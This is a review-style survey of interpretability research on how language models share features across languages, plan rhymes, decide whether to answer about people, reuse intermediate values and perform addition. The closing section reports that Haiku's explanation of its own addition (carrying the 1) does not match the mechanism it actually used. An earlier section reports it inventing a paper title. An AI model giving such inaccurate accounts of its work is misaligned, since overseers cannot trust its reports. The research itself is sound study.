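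The languages shared only part of the mechanism. Of the 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three pruned graphs. English is also the default output. The multilingual features for largeness often act more strongly on the English words, while the other languages depend more on their own output features.

To see how general the sharing is, the researchers compared paragraphs on many topics with their translations. They measured how much the active features overlapped for each pair of languages at each layer, using unrelated paragraphs as a baseline. Features near the input and output were mostly specific to a language, while those in the middle layers were more often shared. Haiku showed more overlap than a smaller model did, especially between languages with different scripts, such as English and Chinese.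 Each model had its own transcoder, so the difference may not come entirely from the models.

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, tested whether sharing depends on a dominant language. They trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text. They then scored each transcoder feature by how evenly it was active across the languages:

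H(f) = −Σ p(l) log p(l)

Here p(l) is language l's share of all the text sequences, across the five languages, in which the feature was active. The researchers scaled the score to range from 0 for a feature active in only one language, such as Arabic, to 1 for a feature equally common in all five.

In the 12-layer models, average scores were highest in the middle layers for every mixture, and also when Harrasse and colleagues trained a model without any English. Shared features can therefore form without a dominant language. Llama-3.2-1B showed the same pattern, but models with only four layers did not. A high score doesn't show that a feature does the same job in each language, because a feature for full stops would also score highly. The evidence that features affect the output comes mainly from the late layers, where replacing one language's features with another's made the second language's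 answer much more likely. Getting exactly the right word usually took further adjustments.

The models still did better in English, even when trained on equal amounts of text in each language. This was partly because the tokenizer split many Arabic words into small fragments, which the first few layers had to reassemble. A shared mechanism in the middle layers is of limited use for a language if the network assembles its words late or poorly.

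In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) looked for shared features in Gemma-3-4B, which processes both images and text. They found features that combine visual and semantic concepts only in the higher layers. Their interventions changed the replacement model rather than Gemma itself, so they are weaker evidence about Gemma than the Haiku experiments are about Haiku.

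### Rhymes planned before the line begins

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph showed that features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected Haiku, which writes one token at a time, to choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

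The two candidates, "rabbit" and "habit", compete. When "rabbit" was suppressed, Haiku wrote a line that ended in "habit", and the words before it changed too. Tracing the word "like" in the original line showed that the "rabbit" features had activated features for comparisons, which led to "like a starving rabbit". The planned word therefore influenced the words before it as well as the ending.

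To test this more widely, the researchers activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems. The next line ended with the chosen word in 70% of cases, whether or not it rhymed. For example, with "green" activated after a first line ending in "delight", Haiku wrote "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green." In the carrot couplet, activating "green" changed the last word only when it was done at the line break.

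The "green" feature, which came from a separate poem, is also active when the word appears in ordinary text. Haiku can therefore reuse a feature to represent both a word it has read and one it is going to write. But in these examples, the mechanism that writes a line towards its planned ending appears only in couplets. The researchers found planned words in only about half the poems they examined. In the others, the transcoder may have lacked features for the planned words, or Haiku may not have planned the ending.

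### Planning in open models

Outside researchers can't repeat these experiments on Haiku because Anthropic has not released the model's parameters. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a simpler test and applies it to 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

They worked with ten groups of rhyming words, such as those ending in "-ing". For each group, they averaged a model's activity at the end of 85 opening lines of couplets. They then subtracted one group's average from another's, multiplied the difference by 1.5, and added the resulting vector at a single position while the model wrote a new couplet. Most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the right one. In one example, Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without the vector and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" with the vector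 for "-ight".

Maar and colleagues also removed the last word from second lines that a model had written, and had the same model finish each one without seeing the first line. All the models chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance. The researchers conclude that this kind of planning is universal in models with at least one billion parameters.

Hanna and Ameisen reached a more cautious conclusion about the Qwen-3 models. They counted a word as planned only if it caused the model both to write earlier words that prepare for it and to produce the word itself later. Their simplest test used sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must choose "an" over "a" before writing "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always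 chose "a".

The larger models had features for the planned word that made "an" more likely. Switching them off made "an" less likely where it was correct, and multiplying their activity by five improved many of the cases that had failed, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The effect mostly disappeared when Hanna and Ameisen held all the other features fixed, so the planned word influences "an" largely through other features.

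Smaller models sometimes computed the right answer but couldn't use it to choose an earlier word. For example, they could calculate that one dog remained after four of five had left, but wrote "there are 1 dog". In Spanish, where a model has to choose "el" or "la" before a noun, the planning features responded to the English word for the noun. English nouns have no grammatical gender, which may partly explain why the Spanish experiments were less successful. If so, sharing a representation across languages can lose information that one of them needs.

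For couplets, Hanna and Ameisen traced a different circuit. Qwen-3 models wrote most of the second line with little sign of planning. Near its end, features representing that position made attention heads attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound. Changing the sound features there produced the new rhyme in about 40% of cases in the larger models, while the largest normally rhymed about 60% of the time. But the lines the models wrote after the change made the new rhyme no easier to reach than the original lines did.

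Both studies find that open models carry information about the rhyme forward. They reach different conclusions about whether the models prepare for it, partly because their tests differ. Maar and colleagues require only that the models beat chance, so a slight tendency is enough to pass. The subject of a couplet could also help them pass, because a first line ending in "night" may lead to a second line about darkness, in which "light" is a likely word anyway. Hanna and Ameisen's test is stricter, but they were still changing the sound features when the model chose the last word, which could hide a small contribution from the rest of the line.

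Their results also weaken the case for a general planning subroutine. They conclude that Qwen-3 learns planning "piecemeal", with different mechanisms for articles and couplets, depending partly on how common and useful each case is in training. In both mechanisms, features for a future word activate features that prepare for it, but this similarity doesn't mean that the mechanisms share components.

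### Familiar names and wrong answers

When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku replies that it can't find a record of such a person. The attribution graph for this reply contains "can't answer" features that seem to be on by default whenever Haiku answers as an assistant. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen the "can't answer" features. The unfamiliar-name features also appear to be on by default, and any name can activate them.

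Lindsey and colleagues asked the same question about Michael Jordan, and Haiku answered "Basketball". Features specific to Jordan activated general features for known people and known answers, which suppressed the "can't answer" features. Activating these general features in the Batkin prompt made Haiku name a sport, seemingly at random. Suppressing the known-answer features in the Jordan prompt sometimes produced replies such as "Hypothetical", as if the question had no clear answer.

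The same features also affect answers to a different kind of question. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. Several of the known-person and known-answer features from the Jordan prompt were active, though more weakly. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer. For Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study, none of the known-answer features was active and Haiku said that it couldn't name a paper, but it invented one when the researchers activated those features.

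This is some of the best evidence of reuse in the Haiku work. The features recur across different people and questions, and changing them has the expected effect each time. It also suggests how reuse can cause errors. The features appear to detect that a name is familiar, which usually means Haiku can answer a question about the person. For Karpathy, familiarity was enough to suppress "can't answer" even though Haiku couldn't answer that particular question correctly. A separate check for each kind of question might have avoided this mistake, but Haiku would have had to learn much more.

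The account is incomplete. Activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make Haiku decline the Jordan question, and most of the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Other parts of the network probably also affect whether Haiku answers.

### One inferred value for several questions

None of these cases tests directly whether an intermediate result that a model has worked out can serve several later computations. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, come closer in experiments mostly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They use a new method, the Jacobian lens, which looks for directions in the residual stream that make a model more likely to produce a given word, now or later in the text:

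direction for token t at layer ℓ = u(t) · J(ℓ)

As in the logit lens, u(t) is the stored vector for token t. J(ℓ) measures how a small change at layer ℓ affects the final layer, averaged over 1,000 prompts and over the current and later positions. The logit lens is the special case where J(ℓ) is the identity matrix. To replace one concept with another, the researchers measure how strongly each concept's direction is present and swap the two amounts, leaving the rest of the stream unchanged.

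In one test, researchers gave the model prompts about the capital, language and continent of France, and swapped the directions for France and China. The same swap produced the correct answers for China on all three. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps like this worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. This shows that the model can use one representation to answer several kinds of question. But the prompts name France, so the model doesn't have to infer the country. As with Dallas and Oakland, a swap can succeed just because it changes the input.

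A passage in Spanish provides a better test, because the text never names its language. The researchers asked several questions about such passages and exchanged the directions for Spanish and French while the model processed the question:

| Question or task | Normal answer | Answer after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Which language is this? | Spanish | French |
| A famous author in this language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
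| The word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| The currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Does the passage switch language? (it does) | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the exchange changed the answers to the first four kinds of question on almost every trial but had almost no effect on the last two tasks. Several later computations therefore use the same inferred value, but some tasks that depend on the language do not. The model must use information about the language in some other form to continue the text in Spanish. The word "Spanish" was about equally readable in the stream for all the tasks, which confirms that a readable value can be present without affecting the answer.

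An experiment on line length gave a similar result. When the model continued a passage with regular line breaks, the lens showed no numbers, and swapping lengths in the forties for lengths in the sixties did not change where the model broke the line. When the researchers asked for a line's length, the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65, and when they asked for the first letter of the length, it changed the answer from F to S. The model evidently has the length in each case, but puts it in the more widely usable form only when a question requires it.

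Gurnee and colleagues also tested 50 two-step questions, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Replacing the model's internal "spider" direction with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Replacing the intermediate value in this way made the expected answer rank first in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. These replacements worked in earlier layers than replacing the answer itself, by a median of about 17%. This is evidence against the possibility that the "spider" direction worked only because it already contained some of the answer "8".

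The method also gave results similar to those from the first Haiku graphs on opposites and couplets. Replacing the English directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer" changed a Chinese answer to the Chinese word for "long". After "The soldier marched into the night", Sonnet originally ended the next line with "coming fight". Replacing the planned word "fight" with "light" changed both words, giving "morning light".

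Another result suggests that different questions use the same format for an intermediate value. For 90 two-step questions, the researchers represented each intermediate value by averaging activity from prompts that implied it through different clues and asked different questions about it. Swapping the part of this average that the Jacobian lens captures gave the expected answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest worked in only 28%, although it contained most of the variation. An average over such different prompts would be of little use if each question stored the value in its own way.

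This is good evidence of a shared value, but a subroutine also needs a shared part that computes the value. Different parts of the network could identify Spanish in different prompts and write the same result to the residual stream. The exchange changes only that result, so it would succeed whether or not the part that produced it is shared. The lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token. Outside checks are still limited, though Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

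### Why parallel paths blur the division into modules

Lindsey and colleagues found several paths active on almost every prompt. If a model consisted of clean modules, a task would instead pass through them one after another, and removing a module would stop every task that needed it. When the model is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, features specific to him and a general "say a sport" path both promote "Basketball". When it is asked about Michael Batkin, a path for naming a sport is also active, but a competing "can't answer" path outweighs it. The researchers also found similar competition between paths that promote complying with a request and paths that promote refusing it.

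Two intermediate conclusions can also compete. The researchers described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain, and asked which other symptom to check for. Haiku chose visual disturbances, a sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt did not name. Features for pre-eclampsia were active, but so were features for an alternative diagnosis, disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts. Suppressing the pre-eclampsia features changed the answer to decreased appetite, which is common in those disorders.

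Some paths compute different things. In addition, one path computes the last digit of the sum and another its approximate size. Other paths overlap, such as the two routes to "Austin". Features near the output may also work against the answer. In the Dallas prompt, a late feature lowers the score of "Austin" when that word is likely to come next. The researchers suspect that such features keep the model from becoming too confident, but they aren't sure.

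Overlap makes ablation harder to interpret. In an invented example, the two-step route adds 3 points to the score of "Austin", the shortcut adds 2, and "Austin" needs at least 1.5 to beat every other word. Removing either route leaves the answer unchanged, so testing them one at a time would suggest that the model needs neither, but removing both would change the answer. Researchers could miss a part that several tasks share in the same way if each task also had a shortcut.

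The researchers often set features to negative values, which can overcome this problem. In the example, changing the two-step route from +3 to −3 leaves "Austin" with −1, even though the shortcut is still active. This shows that the route can change the answer, but not that the model would have answered differently without it.

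## Addition as a test case

Several groups have worked out how language models add small numbers. They used different models and units of analysis, so comparing their results shows how far the methods agree. Addition is also a promising place to look for a subroutine because, in Li and Subramani's comparison of six tasks, it was the only one whose exclusive components mattered mainly for that task.

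### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and traced how it reached its answer, 95. To find out what each feature responds to, they recorded its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted it against the two numbers. A feature for sums of a certain size appears as a diagonal band, and a feature for numbers ending in 9 appears as evenly spaced stripes.

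The graph has separate paths for the size of the sum and for its last digit. On the size path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for that rough combination, which activates features for sums near 92. On the last-digit path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a lookup feature for that pair of digits, which activates features for sums ending in 5. The paths meet at features for sums ending in 95, which raise the score of the answer. (There is also a path of medium precision.)

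This procedure gets the tens digit right without carrying a 1, as long as the estimate is within five of the true sum. Here the estimate is 92, and the closest number ending in 5 is 95, which is three away. The next closest, 85, is seven away.

To test the graph, the researchers reversed the sign of groups of features in Haiku. Reversing the "ends in 6" features weakened the whole last-digit path but left the size path mostly intact. Haiku then confidently answered 98, which is about the right size but ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. By the same logic, reversing the "ends in 9" features should have given 92, since 6 + 6 is 12, but Haiku answered 91, so the 98 may be partly luck. Reversing the rough-size features for either number weakened the size path but not the last-digit path.

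The two addition paths supply different information, and Haiku needs both, but either of the two routes from Dallas to Austin might be enough alone because they support the same answer.

### Why the network needs a lookup step

Ameisen and colleagues point out that a feature, which becomes active when its total input passes a threshold, can't detect a sum directly from the two numbers. Suppose a feature is meant to respond whenever the sum is 5. Let p(a) be what the first number contributes to its input, q(b) what the second contributes, and t the threshold. To respond to 1 + 4 and to 2 + 3, the feature needs:

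p(1) + q(4) > t and p(2) + q(3) > t

Adding the two conditions and regrouping gives:

[p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)] > 2t

At least one of the brackets must be larger than t, so the feature would also respond to 1 + 3 or to 2 + 4. The network therefore needs an intermediate step between the numbers and their sum, and the lookup features provide one. The argument applies to the model's own neurons as well as to transcoder features, so the lookup step is less likely to be just an artefact of the transcoder.

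Ameisen and colleagues checked whether the pattern holds beyond 36 + 59 by examining the global weights, which are the same for every prompt, between features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums. Most of these weights made sense. Features for one of the numbers connect to lookup features, which connect to features for the sum. The smaller 18-layer model, in which 2,931 features are prominent on two-digit sums, has the same structure.

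Many of these features also raise the scores of suitable answers directly. For example, the lookup feature for 6 and 9 raises the scores of all numbers ending in 5. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last few layers.

### The same lookup outside written sums

Lindsey and colleagues searched ordinary text for places where the lookup feature for 6 and 9 was active, and found it in passages without any written sum. One was a table of astronomical measurements with start and end times. Earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes and the current one had started at minute 6, so the next number to predict was 45. Another was a table of monthly costs, where the cost had to rise from $26,880 to about $35,800.

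The most surprising cases were academic citations. The journal *Polymer* published its first volume in 1960 and volume 36 in 1995, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year. When Haiku predicts the year in such a citation, the attribution graph contains five recognisable features from the graphs for plain sums, along with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0.

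The researchers then replaced the lookup feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, and Haiku's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. Suppressing the original feature without replacing it also changed the prediction, mostly through the sum features that depend on it.

This is stronger evidence of reuse than the swap of Texas for California, because completing a citation isn't another version of "36+59=". The feature does the same job in both tasks, and later features use its output in the same way. But the intervention was only done on the citation. For the tables, the evidence is that the feature was active where its output would be useful. It is also unclear how Haiku recognises that a citation requires addition, or how it selects the numbers to add.

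A subroutine should also be able to supply an intermediate result. Haiku correctly completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. In the graph, the features for 4 + 5 raise the score of "9", as they would in a plain sum. These features, together with features for the type of expression, also activate later features that use the 9 in the multiplication. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that this may be a general strategy, in which the lookup features do the basic arithmetic and other features determine what happens to the result.

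### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2024 by studying individual neurons. They examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, and Llama 3 8B and 70B on prompts with two numbers and one of the four basic arithmetic operations, using only those the model answered correctly.

In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the final token position, where MLP blocks in the middle and later layers produce the answer. This circuit accounted for 96% of the model's performance on the researchers' measure. About 200 neurons in each of these layers, or 1.5% of each layer's neurons, were enough to preserve most of that performance.

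The researchers then compared each important neuron with a set of simple rules, such as "the first number is even". A neuron matched a rule if there was enough overlap between the prompts that activated it most and the prompts the rule covers. They matched 91% of the 3,200 neurons they examined for each operation. That figure alone is not very strong evidence, because people chose the rules after looking at the neurons and each neuron could match any of them.

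Their ablations are more convincing. Switching off all the neurons for one rule reduced accuracy on the prompts it covered by an average of 29%, from a starting 95%, and usually reduced accuracy less on other prompts. Because several rules support each answer, accuracy didn't collapse. Switching off neurons for all the rules that applied to a given prompt reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons for rules that didn't apply.

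The researchers found that the sums Llama got wrong had more matching neurons on average than the ones it got right, although one would expect a model to fail on sums that few of its rules cover. On the sums it got wrong, the matching neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer.

The rules also seem to remain important as training continues. Nikankin and colleagues examined saved versions of Pythia from step 23,000, the earliest with good arithmetic, to the final step, 143,000. In every version, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero. They found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier mechanism.

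The same data contain some evidence of reuse. About 45% of the neurons important for each operation were unique to it, and the rest also mattered for at least one other. But two operations could share a neuron without calculating the answer in the same way. For example, a neuron that detects when the first number is even could be useful in both addition and multiplication.

### Numbers on a helix

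In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) began with how a model represents numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which correctly answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of sums of two numbers below 100.

When they examined GPT-J's vectors for the numbers from 0 to 360, they found patterns that repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, as well as a component that increased roughly in a straight line up to 99. They combined these patterns, and one that repeats every 100 numbers, in a single formula:

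h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

Here h(a) is the residual stream vector for the number a, and C is a matrix fitted to the model's activity. With one value of T, the formula describes a helix, a curve that circles while moving steadily forward. With four values, each number has a position on four circles at once.

To add two numbers on such dials, one adds their angles. For 36 + 59, the angles work out as follows:

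| Numbers per full turn | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Sum of the angles | What it implies about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | It is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Its last two digits are 95 |

Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, a name from earlier work on small networks. They report that in GPT-J, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the final position. MLP blocks 14 to 18 turn them into the helix for the sum, and blocks 19 to 27 convert that helix into an answer.

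They tested the formula by activation patching, which here meant taking the vector for the first number in one sum and inserting it while the model processed a sum with a different first number. At the layer where this had the largest effect, the real vector raised the score of the original sum's answer by 8.34, and the vector calculated from the formula raised it by 7.21. A vector built from the same number of principal components, the directions in which the activity varies most, raised it by 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the formula's success isn't just a result of its flexibility.

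The helix formula also worked well for subtracting 23, but it did worse than the principal components for dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0. So addition and subtraction appear to share a format for numbers, while some other tasks probably use information that the helix leaves out.

### One computation at several levels

Kantamneni and Tegmark describe an algorithm for addition, while the title of Nikankin and colleagues' paper says there isn't one. Both papers study GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so the difference can't come only from the choice of model.

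Much of the difference between the helix and heuristics accounts comes from their level of description. The helix describes the format of the numbers, and the heuristics describe the neurons that use that format. For example, a neuron for even results responds to one position in the helix's cycle of period 2, and a neuron for results ending in 5 to one position in its cycle of period 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the activity of individual neurons with the same periodic waves, and Ameisen and colleagues note that some of these neurons look much like the features they found in Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues also consider Haiku's size and last-digit paths to be essentially low- and high-precision versions of the Clock method.

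The heuristics could also be what turns the dials. Simply adding two vectors does not add their angles, because that requires products:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

Many threshold units, each responding to a particular combination of inputs, can approximate such products. If these models compute the products this way, the rotation describes the combined effect of the lookups.

Some disagreement remains. Some important features in Haiku respond to numbers that start with certain digits, such as 95 followed by any third digit, and Ameisen and colleagues say the waves can't describe these features. Exact rotation would always give the right answer, but GPT-J gets almost a fifth of these sums wrong, so the helix must be an approximation. It would be useful to know whether the helix predicts which sums the model gets wrong.

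None of these accounts describes the general method that children learn, which works digit by digit and can handle numbers of any length. The lookup for 6 and 9 can be reused, both for 36 + 59 and for working out the year of a journal, but it covers only one pair of digits. A model needs many such lookups and a good estimate of the size of the sum. Nikankin and colleagues note that their models store numbers of up to three digits as single tokens, and that models which read one digit at a time might add differently.

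### From digits to number words

A subroutine for addition should work whether the sum is in digits or in words. De Varda and colleagues found a link between the use of digit neurons and accuracy on word sums. That finding relied on estimated effects, so they also tested it by intervention. They gave a model a word sum with its plus and minus signs swapped, and copied in the activity of the digit neurons from the original sum. This restored more of the model's original preference on sums it had answered correctly than on those it had got wrong. The relationship was positive in 35 of 38 combinations of model and language, and much stronger than for random neurons.

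This confirms that the neurons affect the answer, though they may only represent the numbers. Llama 3.1 8B's uncertainty about its next token predicted correct answers about as well as its use of digit neurons did in English, and considerably better in Spanish and Italian.

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, tested transfer more directly. They found a circuit for one task, kept only its connections active while the model did another task, and measured how much of the model's normal preference for the right answer remained. The calculations had three terms, such as 2 * 1 + 3, and each circuit contained 2.5% of the model's connections. The table shows how much of that preference four circuits preserved on calculations written in digits, where 1 means all of it and 0 means none.

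| Model | Circuit for digit calculations | Circuit for word calculations | Circuit for spelling out an expression | Circuit for subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

In the Llama and Qwen models, the circuit for calculations written in words worked about as well on digits as the digit circuit did. Kisako and colleagues conclude that circuits depend on the ability a task requires, not on its vocabulary. However, the circuit for spelling out "2 * 1 + 3" as "two times one plus three", which takes no calculation, achieved most of the word circuit's performance on digits. Part of the transfer may therefore come from reading numbers. The researchers suspect that the spelling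 circuits contained unnecessary connections, and when they used the smallest adequate circuit for each task in Qwen3-8B, the spelling circuits transferred less well.

They also asked models which part of an expression to calculate first. The circuit for this question worked poorly on the calculation itself, scoring between 0.03 and 0.29. So these models may not work through an expression step by step, although Haiku seems to do so with (4 + 5) * 3. However, the test scored only the first token of the answer, and even on its own task the circuit reproduced only about half of the full model's preference, or a quarter in Gemma.

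### How Haiku explains its answer

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for 36 + 59 in a conversation and then asked how it had got 95. Haiku replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The graph for its answer of 95 in that conversation contained the same kinds of features as before, with no carrying.

The explanation is partly right, because the network does look up 6 + 9, but it leaves out the estimate of the sum's size and adds a step that the graph does not contain. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. Haiku learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, but it developed its own way of adding because that helped it predict the right number. Training doesn't require the two to match, so a model's description of its steps is poor evidence about which parts it uses.
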